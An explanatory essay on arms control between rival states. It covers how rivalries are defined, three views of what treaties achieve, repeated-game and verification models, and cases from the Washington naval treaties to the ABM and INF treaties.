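# Arms control between rival states: an end to competition or a basis for cooperation?

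## What can an arms control agreement between rivals be for?

Arms control is any agreed restraint between states on the number, type, placement or use of weapons, or on related activities. It can be a detailed treaty, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It can also be much looser, as in 1991 and 1992, when Washington and Moscow made parallel pledges on nuclear weapons, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, without a treaty. Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, count both kinds. They note that people came to expect a formal treaty, inspections and some means of enforcement during the Cold War, but that arms control requires none of these.

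Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of weapons as a goal in itself. A treaty that abolishes a weapon is both disarmament and arms control, but the two can also conflict. An arms controller may accept more weapons of a certain kind if the increase makes war less likely, while a disarmer has no reason to.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether the parties are keeping an agreement. The evidence may come from satellites, data the parties exchange, or inspectors on the ground.

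A confidence-building measure is a step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons, such as a hotline between capitals or advance notice of a military exercise. *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, uses the term more broadly, for formal security agreements that make military surprise less likely, including arms limits. It lists 303 such treaties and organisations between 1945 and 2006, among 125 pairs of states that were rivals or had been. Hostile states evidently do reach security agreements, but the dataset doesn't show whether these agreements help, because the researchers ranked each one by its expected effectiveness rather than by what happened afterwards.

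An arms control agreement is an odd thing for enemies to sign, because it makes each side's safety depend partly on the other's good behaviour. Each may hold fewer weapons than a cautious planner would want given the threat, and may have to open secret sites to foreign inspectors. Larsen and Wirtz call this a high-stakes gamble. States have taken it anyway, and there is no settled account of what they were trying to achieve.

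### How scholars decide that two states are rivals

A rivalry is a lasting relationship in which two states see each other as threatening competitors and repeatedly clash or prepare to clash. A small number of rival pairs account for a large share of the world's wars. *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (2008) counts rivals on opposite sides in 58 of the 75 wars since 1816, including 21 of the 23 since 1945.

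One way to identify rivalries is to count militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Diehl and Goertz identified 1,166 rivalries since 1816 this way and classed 63 of them as enduring. Klein, Goertz and Diehl (2006), in *The New Rivalry Dataset*, extended the data to 2001 and paid more attention to whether successive disputes were connected. Thresholds differ between scholars. Cox (2010), in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don’t—End*, draws his cases from a list that requires five disputes over 25 years, linked by a clear issue.

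The other way to identify rivals is to ask what leaders believed. Thompson, Sakuwa and Hosur Suhas, in *Analyzing strategic rivalries in world politics*, define strategic rivals as states that view one another as threatening competitors and treat each other as enemies. To find them, Thompson and his earlier co-authors searched diplomatic histories and news reports for when decision-makers began to see another state that way.

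How researchers identify rivals matters a good deal for arms control. Poast (2020) points out in *Competitors, Adversaries, or Enemies?* that counting disputes leaves out pairs of states that arm against each other but never fight. Those may be the very pairs in which restraint worked. According to Dreyer, in *Perceptions of Rivalry*, 85.5 per cent of Thompson's 173 strategic rivalries produced at least one militarised dispute, which leaves about 25 that produced none. Using past disputes to identify the states that will have more of them is also somewhat circular.

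Defining rivalry by perceptions is also difficult because a historian has to judge them, and Cox objects that rivals should be real threats to one another as well as perceived ones. The resulting lists range from 34 rivalries to 290, and Cox reports a comparison of six lists in which only 23 rivalries appeared in all six. Any statistic about "rivals" therefore depends on which list it uses. It is fairly safe to call the United States and China rivals. *Strategic Rivalries*, a US Army War College publication, names them as a pair that fits both a loose definition (competitors who expect future conflict) and a stricter one.

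Each method also implies its own idea of how a rivalry ends. If a rivalry is defined by disputes, it ends after enough years without one; if it is defined by perceptions, it ends when leaders stop treating the other state as a threatening competitor. Cox looks for a settlement. He treats the rivalry between Egypt and Israel as over because they signed a peace treaty in 1979. Syria and Israel became rivals at the same time but reached only a disengagement agreement, so he treats their rivalry as less intense than it was but unfinished. This is a sensible reading of the two cases, but it would be a poor general rule for judging treaties, because it makes it true by definition that signing one ends a rivalry.

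### Three views of what the agreement does

On one view, an arms control agreement between rivals ends their competition, or should be judged by whether it does. The argument for this view starts from the belief that weapons are themselves a major cause of conflict. Each side fears the other's arsenal, so a treaty that lets both arsenals keep growing does not reduce the danger. In an older version of this view, the political settlement comes first, and the treaty formalizes a peace that diplomats have already made. Larsen and Wirtz report that before about 1960, the usual assumption was that political tensions had to ease before states could reach any substantial arms agreement.

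"Closing the competition" can mean ending an arms race, in which both sides stop building against each other in one weapon or in all of them, or ending a rivalry, in which they stop seeing each other as threats. As Dreyer explains, rivals compete over territory, over influence and rank, and over ideology, and limiting missiles does not settle those disputes. An agreement can therefore end an arms race without ending the rivalry. People who praise or attack treaties often confuse the two, but evidence that a treaty ended an arms race does not show that it ended the rivalry.

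On the foundation view, an agreement gives states that remain rivals a basis for ongoing cooperation on shared dangers. Hedley Bull, one of the founders of arms control theory, described arms control as "cooperation between antagonistic pairs of states in the military field". He and his contemporaries Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin reasoned that two enemies could share an interest in avoiding a war that would ruin both, and could act on that interest without first settling their quarrel.

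An arms control agreement adds repeated dealings to a bare truce. Bernauer and colleagues describe how this might work: regular exchanges give each side information it would otherwise have to guess, repeated dealings let a state punish a small breach without abandoning the whole agreement, and a large hostile relationship is divided into smaller questions that can be answered. On this view, distrust is the reason for having a treaty, so it is a mistake to fault one because its signatories still distrust each other.

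On the advantage view, states use agreements to steer a continuing competition towards areas where they are strong. Maurer (2018) gives the fullest account of how they do this in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. A treaty may delay a contest until a state is better prepared. It may also push a land power into competing at sea, or turn a race in numbers into a race in quality that the richer or more inventive side expects to win.

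The other side also has to sign, and Maurer gives several reasons why it might. One government may deceive the other, or a leader in trouble at home may need a treaty more than good terms. The two sides may also want different things. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States held a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleship tonnage, while Japan gained an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific. Or the two sides may make different bets about the long run. Some critics doubt that arms control achieves much, because they think negotiations only record the existing balance of forces.

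### From the causes of war to the purposes of a treaty

Maurer begins with the political scientist Robert Jervis's remark that if arms control is meant to make war less likely, a theory of arms control has to rest on a theory of what causes war. Scholars have not agreed on one. Maurer sorts the leading explanations of war into three groups and shows that each implies a different purpose for arms control.

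Some people blame rivalry between states on influence groups, above all the arms industry and the military institutions around it, which lobby for confrontation and make violence seem normal. They think arms control should aim at disarmament, mainly because cutting weapons weakens the groups that depend on them. They expect this to take a long time and accept small steps, which is why many welcomed the INF Treaty although it covered only one class of missile in two countries. Sceptics reply that arms industries may result from political quarrels rather than cause them. The historical record does not settle the question, since disarmament talks between the world wars did not prevent the second, and the Cold War did not become a direct war between the two sides while both were heavily armed.

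Others say certain weapons can cause war. If attack is easier than defence, or if whoever fires first gains a great deal, two states may fight even though neither intended to. For them, the purpose of arms control is stability, which means limiting weapons that reward a first strike and permitting those that do not. A large missile in a fixed silo is an attractive target, whereas a missile submarine is hard to find, so its crew can wait to fire. Because they blame the technology, they want permanent rules and dislike half-measures. Critics doubt that anyone can sort weapons so neatly into safe and dangerous kinds.

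A third group of explanations blames war on particular states, whether for their ideology, their domestic politics or their wish to overturn the existing order. On this view, peace depends on the more contented powers staying stronger, and the purpose of arms control is to give them an advantage. They should keep treaties while they help and drop them when they do not. This follows from the premise, but the premise is the weak point, since scholars disagree about which states are prone to war and how much an edge in weapons deters them.

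These purposes match the three views only roughly. Advantage fits best, though Maurer ties it to defending the existing order, and a state that wants to overturn that order can also use arms control to gain an advantage. Disarmament is close to the ending view, but it is aimed more at militarism in general than at the quarrel between two particular states, and its supporters are more patient than a strict version of the ending view would allow. Stability and the foundation view match least well. Supporters of both accept that the rivalry will continue, but someone who seeks stability could be content with a good technical rule that never needed further discussion, whereas on the foundation view continuing discussion is much of an agreement's purpose.

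Maurer's categories also differ from the three views in that they describe what people want from an agreement, while the views are claims about what agreements do. A treaty that both governments signed to gain an advantage might still leave them in the habit of consulting each other.

The views can also combine in a single agreement. Maurer's example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one. Inside the Nixon administration, Secretary of State William Rogers and the arms control agency's director, Gerard Smith, wanted tight limits because they thought missile defences would upset the nuclear balance. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought missile defence was an American strength and wanted a dozen sites. In August 1969 the first phase of their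 programme survived the Senate only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Laird and Packard then accepted strict limits, reasoning that if Congress would not pay for a large system, a treaty could at least hold the Soviets to the same low level. The national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, held both positions, telling Nixon that an agreement might preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

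The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was a compromise. It restricted the deployment of missile defenses immediately, but it allowed research to continue and included a withdrawal clause, which the Soviet negotiators thought unnecessary. In the 1980s supporters of disarmament also came to support the treaty, arguing that deep cuts in missiles were possible only while neither side had a missile shield. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001. The treaty had not ended the Soviet-American rivalry, but by then it had limited missile defenses for almost thirty years, including the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed.

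### Four things to look for

Motives are hard to establish, especially on the Soviet side, where Maurer notes that historians have few documents. He also warns against treating negotiations alone as a sign of cooperation. It is safer to look at what the parties did. Four observations distinguish the views reasonably well.

| What to observe | If the ending view is right | If the foundation view is right | If the advantage view is right |
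|---|---|---|---|
| When rivals sign | As hostility fades, or shortly before a lasting fall in it | In the middle of the rivalry, often after a scare that both sides shared | When one side cannot keep up, or each expects the limits to hurt the other more |
| Weapons left unlimited | Both sides cut back there too | Building may continue, but the most dangerous new weapons come up in later talks | Money and engineers move there, and each side keeps its own strengths out of the text |
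| Joint bodies when relations worsen | They have little to do while the rivalry is over, and fail if it revives | They keep meeting and settling questions | They work only as long as a party gains from them |
| When the agreement lapses | Little changes, because no competition is left to resume | Both sides lose information and try to save or replace parts of the agreement | A state that prepared for the lapse quickly builds what the agreement had forbidden |

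Some of these observations help more than others in deciding between the views. Continued building of weapons that the agreement doesn't limit is evidence against the view that agreements end competition, but it hardly helps to choose between the other two views, because both allow for it. That choice depends more on whether the rivals ever negotiate over the new weapons. The conduct of joint bodies when relations are bad is more telling. If a commission keeps answering awkward questions while its governments threaten each other, that is hard to explain if the agreement ended the competition, and the search for advantage only partly explains it.

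An advocate of disarmament who is willing to wait can call any treaty signed during a rivalry a first step. This may be true, but it cannot be tested unless the advocate specifies a period within which hostility must fall.

After the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, a wave of American testing and deployment followed, as Laird and Packard would have wished. This closely fits the advantage column's entry for lapses. But it is only one treaty, and Maurer chose it to show how purposes mix. Evidence from a larger number of treaties is hard to find. Bernauer and colleagues recorded when each of their agreements began but in most cases not when a state left, so their data cannot show what followed a departure.

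## Why would states that expect to remain rivals limit their arms?

The classic answer, from Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), is that enemies share an interest in avoiding a ruinous war. The book summed up new thinking in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1960, according to Arms Control Wonk's blog post *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), which ranks it as the most important book on the subject. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that the idea sounded strange at the time. Most Americans saw military policy and disarmament as separate or even opposed subjects, and anyone who spoke of interests shared with Moscow risked sounding soft on communism.

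Even cold warriors admitted that the two sides could negotiate about some things. Schelling and Halperin claimed that the two sides also had a common interest in the weapons themselves, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. Each could gain even from making the other side's forces safer, because a state whose forces can survive an attack can wait before using them. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, noted that an agreement to guard against surprise attack might remove no weapons at all. He also accepted the grim implication that a standoff between two forces that can devastate cities but cannot reach the enemy's missiles resembles an exchange of hostages, since neither side has a reason to strike first.

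### How arming for safety can make both sides less safe

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm. This can happen even if neither government wants a war or an advantage. One state builds missiles because it is afraid, and the other sees the missiles without recognising the fear behind them and builds its own. If neither understands how its behaviour looks to the other, hostility grows with each round.

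Schelling worried most about an extreme and fast version of this, which he called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". If striking first gives an advantage and both governments think war is likely, even a government that wants peace may attack, because it expects the other to attack if it waits. Its preparations alarm the other side, whose own preparations then confirm the first government's fear.

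Jervis contrasts this view with deterrence theory, which holds that wars start when a state looks too weak to resist. Britain tried to satisfy Germany's supposed security needs in the 1930s, and war still followed. Reassurance lowers the danger if the rival is frightened, but it may invite an attack if the rival is ambitious. Schelling stressed reassurance in his work on arms control and firmness in his work on deterrence. Jervis notes that early arms control writers rarely said outright that the United States would be better off if Soviet missiles were hard to destroy, although their argument implied it.

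An aggressive rival leaves less room for agreement, but still some. Jervis points out that the armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other, even though they were fighting to the finish. A more difficult objection is that safety at the nuclear level may make smaller wars more tempting, since neither side would believe a threat to answer a limited attack with an all-out one. Some American strategists concluded that too much stability would be dangerous for the United States, which had promised to defend Western Europe. Jervis replies that small wars can get out of hand. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, and the incident helped persuade President Kennedy that the confrontation had to end. But Jervis admits that this reply creates a problem for arms control, because if fear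 of losing control keeps leaders careful, an agreement that removed that fear entirely would make them bolder.

### Restraint without trust: a worked example

None of this explains why a state would keep its promise once it had made one. Each side would like the other to hold back while it arms in secret. Game theorists describe this with the Prisoners' Dilemma, here with payoffs for two states, A and B:

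| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A arms** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If the two states meet only once, both arm. A does better by arming if B holds back (5 instead of 3) and also if B arms (1 instead of 0), and B faces the same payoffs. They end up with 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

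Now let them face the same choice every year, with no end in sight, and let both follow a simple rule: hold back until someone cheats, then arm for ever. Write *w* for the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one. A payoff of 3 next year is worth 3*w* today, and a payoff of 3 the year after is worth 3*w*². Permanent restraint is then worth

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

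A state that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good when

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5. A state that cheats gains 2 this year but loses 2 in every later year, so a government that gives next year at least half the weight of this one has no incentive to cheat.

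Slower detection makes cheating more attractive. If the victim needs two rounds to discover the cheating, the cheater collects 5 twice before cooperation ends, and cheating is worth 5 + 5*w* + *w*²/(1 − *w*). The same steps now give 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*², so *w*² must be at least 0.5 and *w* at least about 0.71. If detection took four rounds, the required weight would be about 0.84. For a government with a weight of 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5, while cheating is worth 6.5 if the other side finds out after one round and 8.9 if it takes two. This government would therefore keep an agreement if monitoring exposed cheating after one round but break it if detection took two, with no change in its character or intentions.

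The punishment in the example is harsh, and it has to be fairly harsh to deter cheating. If the victim armed for only one round and then forgave, the cheater would gain 2 this year and lose 2 the next, which still benefits a state that prefers gains now. With a two-round suspension and immediate detection, restraint holds only if *w* is at least about 0.62.

Cooperation breaks down if both states know which round will be the last. In that round there is no later cooperation to lose, so both arm. In the round before, each knows that the other will arm next time regardless, so neither has a reason to hold back and both arm then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. An uncertain end does less harm, because states still give the next round some weight, equal to the value they place on it multiplied by the chance that it will happen. A government that values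 next year at 0.9 of this year, but sees only an even chance that the dealings will continue, has a weight of 0.45 and will cheat. A treaty's expiry date need not act as a last round if both sides expect to negotiate a successor. It is more dangerous if the states expect one side to win the competition outright soon, since the likely winner has little to fear from later retaliation.

The calculation does not require the two states to trust each other or settle their dispute. They can remain enemies in every round and still hold back, so an agreement can work while the rivalry continues. However, the example shows only that restraint is possible. Permanent arming by both sides is also stable, because neither gains by being the only one to stop, and the calculation does not show how two states get from one pattern to the other.

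### A longer future makes the bargaining harder

The example has only one way to cooperate, and it gives both sides the same payoff. Real negotiators have many possible treaties and disagree about which is best. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, therefore modeled two stages in which states first bargain over the terms and then, if they agree, play a repeated game where each chooses whether to keep the agreement.

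His continuous-time model of the second stage gives the same kind of result as the example above. An agreement is easier to enforce when governments care more about the future, detect cheating sooner, gain less from cheating and would be worse off without an agreement. Impatience and the delay in detection enter his condition only as a product, so halving the time it takes to detect cheating helps as much as halving the rate at which governments discount the future. Lopsided treaties are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms has less to lose by breaking them. A state that would suffer badly without a treaty will accept more lopsided terms.

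The surprise comes in the first stage. Fearon models it as a war of attrition. There are two possible deals, each side prefers a different one, both lose something for as long as they have no agreement, and the first to give in gets the worse deal. A government that cares a great deal about the future will enjoy the better deal for a long time, so it has more reason to hold out, and a year's delay also costs it relatively little. Unless one side gives in at once, the expected wait is

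(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]),

where *x* − *y* is the difference between the two deals, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the yearly costs to each side of having no agreement, and *r* is the discount rate, which is low when governments care about the future. Suppose one draft divides the yearly benefit 0.7 to 0.3 and the other reverses the shares, and that having no agreement costs each side 0.5 a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent the expected wait is two and a half years. At 5 per cent it is five years. The patience that makes a promise credible also makes it slower to reach.

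These numbers are only illustrative, and negotiators can usually find more than two deals to discuss. Still, Fearon's model implies that talks may drag on for years precisely because both sides expect an agreement to hold for a long time. Observers tend to draw the opposite conclusion, that the two sides don't want an agreement or don't believe it would hold. But governments that expect cheating have no reason to bargain hard, since they can sign anything and ignore it, or not bother to negotiate. Serious negotiations therefore happen mostly when enforcement looks manageable, so studying them makes enforcement seem less of an obstacle than it is.

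Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, applied similar reasoning to the present great powers. He argued that their leaders did not see the lack of an agreement as dangerous enough, because nothing comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them. He also argued that they feared the other side would demand more if they seemed eager. He suggested that the more Americans stressed the importance of a hotline to Beijing, the more useful it became for China to leave it unanswered to show resolve.

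### Enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that it helps an attacker

Cooperation in the repeated game depends heavily on detecting cheating quickly, which states could arrange by letting in their rivals' inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they don't, given how much they could save. The world spent about 2.7 trillion dollars on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could in principle agree on whatever outcome their arms race would have produced and keep the money. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but inspections could remove that fear. Coe and Vaynman instead point to a transparency-security trade-off, in which the evidence that proves compliance can also help a rival to attack or gain an edge.

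In their model one state might arm and the other watches. In each round the watching state either offers a settlement or takes some costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to spend money on a secret effort to arm, which may or may not succeed that round. An agreement consists of a more generous offer in return for not arming. Leaving out the discounting of future rounds, the potential cheater keeps its word only if

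[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

*S* is the value that the agreement saves by avoiding arms spending or conflict, and it is the most that the watching state can offer as a reward. λ is the chance that one round of secret effort succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what the cheater gains from success compared with being caught, and *k* is what the effort costs. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation. The two conditions for a workable deal follow from this:

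- Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, so τ has a minimum. The minimum rises if the state could arm quickly or if success would shift the balance of power a long way. A ceiling of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less watching than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when the other side already has a hundred.
- Monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather use the information in a war or an arms race than keep the agreement. This sets a maximum.

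If spying and satellites alone reach the minimum, the two sides can make a deal without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. If not, they need an open deal, which is possible only when the minimum is below the maximum. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to two states that can each arm and inspect, with much the same result.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could reach a deal however strong the temptation to cheat. Suppose one state could acquire a decisive weapon quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slower state would learn of a breach at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed, and both would save money until then. On this account, the main obstacle to a deal is that inspections can also expose other secrets. This problem is mild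 when a weapon is large, slow to build and kept away from those secrets. It is severe when the banned activity is small and looks civilian, or takes place on military bases. Inspectors could check a ban on producing nuclear bomb material at a few big plants, but a ban on turning freely available material into bombs might require them to visit any base where someone could disguise the work as conventional explosives testing.

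### The trade-off in Iraq, between the world wars and in the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the argument in three settings. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors tried to confirm that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Outside intelligence could not verify the suspension, because Iraq had hidden its nuclear work well before the war and much of its biological programme for years afterwards. Yet Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that he did so to protect his life. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, also guarded him, and he lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him at the time,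 and the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams. Captured tapes record Saddam and senior officials discussing the risk to the regime's internal security. Most American officials read the obstruction as proof that he had weapons to hide.

The evidence on Saddam's motives is strong, but Coe and Vaynman go too far when they say the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That assumes proof of disarmament would have satisfied Washington, which was already working to remove Saddam and might have had other reasons to want him gone.

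Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but never aircraft or land forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civil to military production, and any country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so limits on either would have required inspectors on the ground. Such inspection was feasible, as even the French admitted, because the Allies had done it in defeated Germany. But Britain refused to accept it at home because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Ministers feared that if inspectors exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against a German attack. American officials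 worried about what Japan might learn from inspections about the defences of the Philippines.

Another explanation is that governments tried to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little sign of this in the British and American records. Negotiators did raise the distinction, but each country classed the weapons it relied on as defensive. The trade-off explains well why governments chose battleships as the weapon to limit, but it does not explain the ten-to-six ratio between the American and Japanese fleets, which resulted from the kind of bargaining that Fearon describes.

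Coe and Vaynman compare Cold War negotiations that failed with later ones, on similar weapons, that succeeded. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately concluded that they did not want Soviet inspectors at some of their own plants either. By 1972, when the two governments concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), spy satellites could count missile silos and submarines, and Washington had dropped its demand for inspections. The negotiators had also switched from limiting missiles, which the satellites could not reliably count, to limiting launchers, which they could. But satellites do not fully explain the later agreement, because Moscow had also objected to the 1964 freeze on the ground that it would have fixed the Soviet Union in second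 place.

The INF Treaty of 1987 is the most detailed example. Satellites alone could not verify compliance because the missiles were on mobile launchers and could be moved at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". As agreement became more likely, American officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors getting near stealth technology and advanced radar, and the CIA suggested giving up on-site inspections altogether. Verification was particularly difficult because one Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would not. The two missiles looked alike from outside and had identical first stages.

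American engineers solved this by designing an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that collected less information. It could measure the second stage of a missile inside its canister, which was enough to tell the two types apart without opening the canister. The final treaty combined the scanner with several other kinds of inspection and left out "anytime, anywhere" inspections. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under these rules but judged the risk acceptable.

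Soviet leaders had changed their minds as well. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think the military was hiding waste and incompetence more than secrets that mattered in a war, and inspections would also give the new general secretary, Mikhail Gorbachev, a better view of his own armed forces.

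The cases are good evidence that the trade-off is real and that governments knew about it. Its overall importance is harder to judge. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure includes all spending in those races, not just the part the trade-off caused. Outsiders must also judge how severe the trade-off was mostly from what officials said about it, and officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always cite the danger of spies.

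States can reduce this trade-off in several ways. Better satellites reduce the need for inspectors, and open societies have fewer secrets for inspectors to discover. A neutral body could examine everything and report only whether the state was complying, although the CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might doubt that body's neutrality. Negotiators can also exclude the most sensitive sites from monitoring. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Critics called this a gap, but Coe and Vaynman reply that closely monitoring the bases too might have made the agreement unsafe for Iran and therefore impossible.

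### What the models hold fixed

All of these models fix the payoffs at the start and vary information, patience or the chance of being caught, but real governments also change what they want. Jervis, writing just after the INF Treaty, attributed the success of arms control in those years mainly to political change inside the Soviet Union, which altered its whole foreign policy, and less to technical ingenuity. Coe and Vaynman's own evidence on the treaty partly supports him. The scanner helped, but Soviet leaders also had to decide that openness was harmless, which their predecessors had refused for decades to accept. Political change can also end arms control. The interwar naval treaties collapsed because new political forces in Germany and Japan no longer wanted to be bound by them, although the ships were no harder to count in the mid-1930s than before.

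Jervis makes a related criticism of the early theorists. He finds it hard to name a single war that was inadvertent, in the sense that both sides would have returned to the previous peace as soon as the fighting began. States mostly fight over political disputes, which limits on weapons do not settle. The theorists also paid too little attention to how each side expected to fare if peace lasted. A state that is content with its position may not attack even when striking first would give it an advantage, while one that expects to decline may attack for a small advantage. In the worked example, a state that expects to decline would expect to get 3, then 2, then less, instead of 3 in every future round, so patience no longer gives it a reason to keep the agreement.

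Domestic politics enters the models only indirectly. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that American hawks and doves fought over most treaties, but their appendix treats this as a disagreement about how likely Soviet cheating was and how much it would matter. If inspections carried no risk, the doves could have accepted whatever monitoring the hawks demanded. That argument covers opponents who worry about cheating, but not those who think a treaty gives away too much even if the other side keeps it. Weisiger expected a significant faction in Congress to oppose any new arms control agreement on that ground. The models also don't allow for a government that negotiates in good faith and then loses power to one that never wanted the agreement. Vaynman's separate work on political volatility comes closer to that problem.

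The models also require very little contact between the two sides. Once a deal is closed, satellites and a credible threat to resume building are enough to sustain it, and the two sides never have to meet again. This arrangement can restrain rivals, but it does not produce the continuing joint work expected under the foundation view.

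## Do limits stop a competition or move it elsewhere?

Negotiators limited battleships in 1922 and missile launchers in 1972, largely because outsiders could count them. Both sets of limits left the signatories free to build many other weapons. If the ending view is right, we would expect the signatories to have cut back on those weapons too. If the advantage view is right, they should have moved money and engineers into those weapons, and the state that pressed for the limits should have gained from the move.

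### Battleships in 1922, cruisers by 1930

The United States, Britain and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War and then began building battleships against one another. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by listing 66 ships, some finished and some under construction, that he wanted the three to give up. They totalled 1.88 million tons, and 30 were American. The Washington Naval Treaty, which the three signed with France and Italy the following February, softened his plan only slightly. The United States gave up 13 of the 15 battleships and battlecruisers it was building, scrapping or sinking eleven and finishing two as aircraft carriers. The signatories also promised to start no new battleships for ten years, apart from two for Britain and a few replacements for France and Italy.

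The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, the next largest warships. It limited only their size, to 10,000 tons, and their guns, to eight inches, and the navies soon treated this maximum as the standard design. By 1930 Britain and its dominions had built or begun 15 cruisers with eight-inch guns and Japan had built or begun 12, while the US Congress had authorised 23. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to limit cruisers but broke down in a quarrel between the Americans and the British, even though the two countries were not enemies. That quarrel supports Winston Churchill's complaint of 1932, quoted by Dodge (2026) in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, that such talks had fixed the attention of leading men on "the competitive aspect of armaments".

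Negotiators did catch up with the cruisers in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which also limited destroyers and submarines:

| Total tonnage allowed | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Cruisers with eight-inch guns (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
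| Cruisers with smaller guns (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The three powers also retired nine more battleships and extended their pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. Japan got equality in submarines and about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in destroyers and light cruisers, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, where its naval staff had demanded 70. Officers accused the civilian government of overruling the navy on a matter of national defence, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that November. Opponents of the treaties gradually took control of the navy. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of another London conference when the others refused it an equal limit.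 The limits expired at the end of that year. In November 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship it had been designing since 1934, which was nearly twice as heavy as the old maximum of 35,000 tons.

The Washington treaty only partly supports the view that arms control ends competition. Neither the United States nor Japan started building a battleship between the treaty's signing and late 1937, so it ended a race in the weapon by which navies then measured their strength. But it did not end the wider naval competition or the rivalry between the two countries.

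The competition in heavy cruisers was also smaller than the battleship competition it replaced. The 15 big ships the United States had under construction in 1921 would have totalled about 618,000 tons, whereas the London treaty allowed it 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the limits, since Congress was already tired of paying for the battleships and might have cancelled some of them anyway.

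The advantage view is weaker here, because it is hard to say who gained. The ratio favoured the United States, but the treaty let Japan turn two unfinished capital ships into the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japanese nationalists found the ratio humiliating, yet it had held back the United States, a much richer country. In 1940, with the treaties gone, Congress voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 per cent, which Japan could not match.

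Dodge, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, judges the naval treaties more harshly. She thinks they did little or nothing to improve relations with the expansionist powers, and left the democracies weaker because people debated compliance instead of German and Japanese intentions. She is right about relations, but her claim about weakness is more doubtful, at least for the United States, which for years built less than the treaties allowed. Congress did not authorise a fleet up to the treaty limits until 1934.

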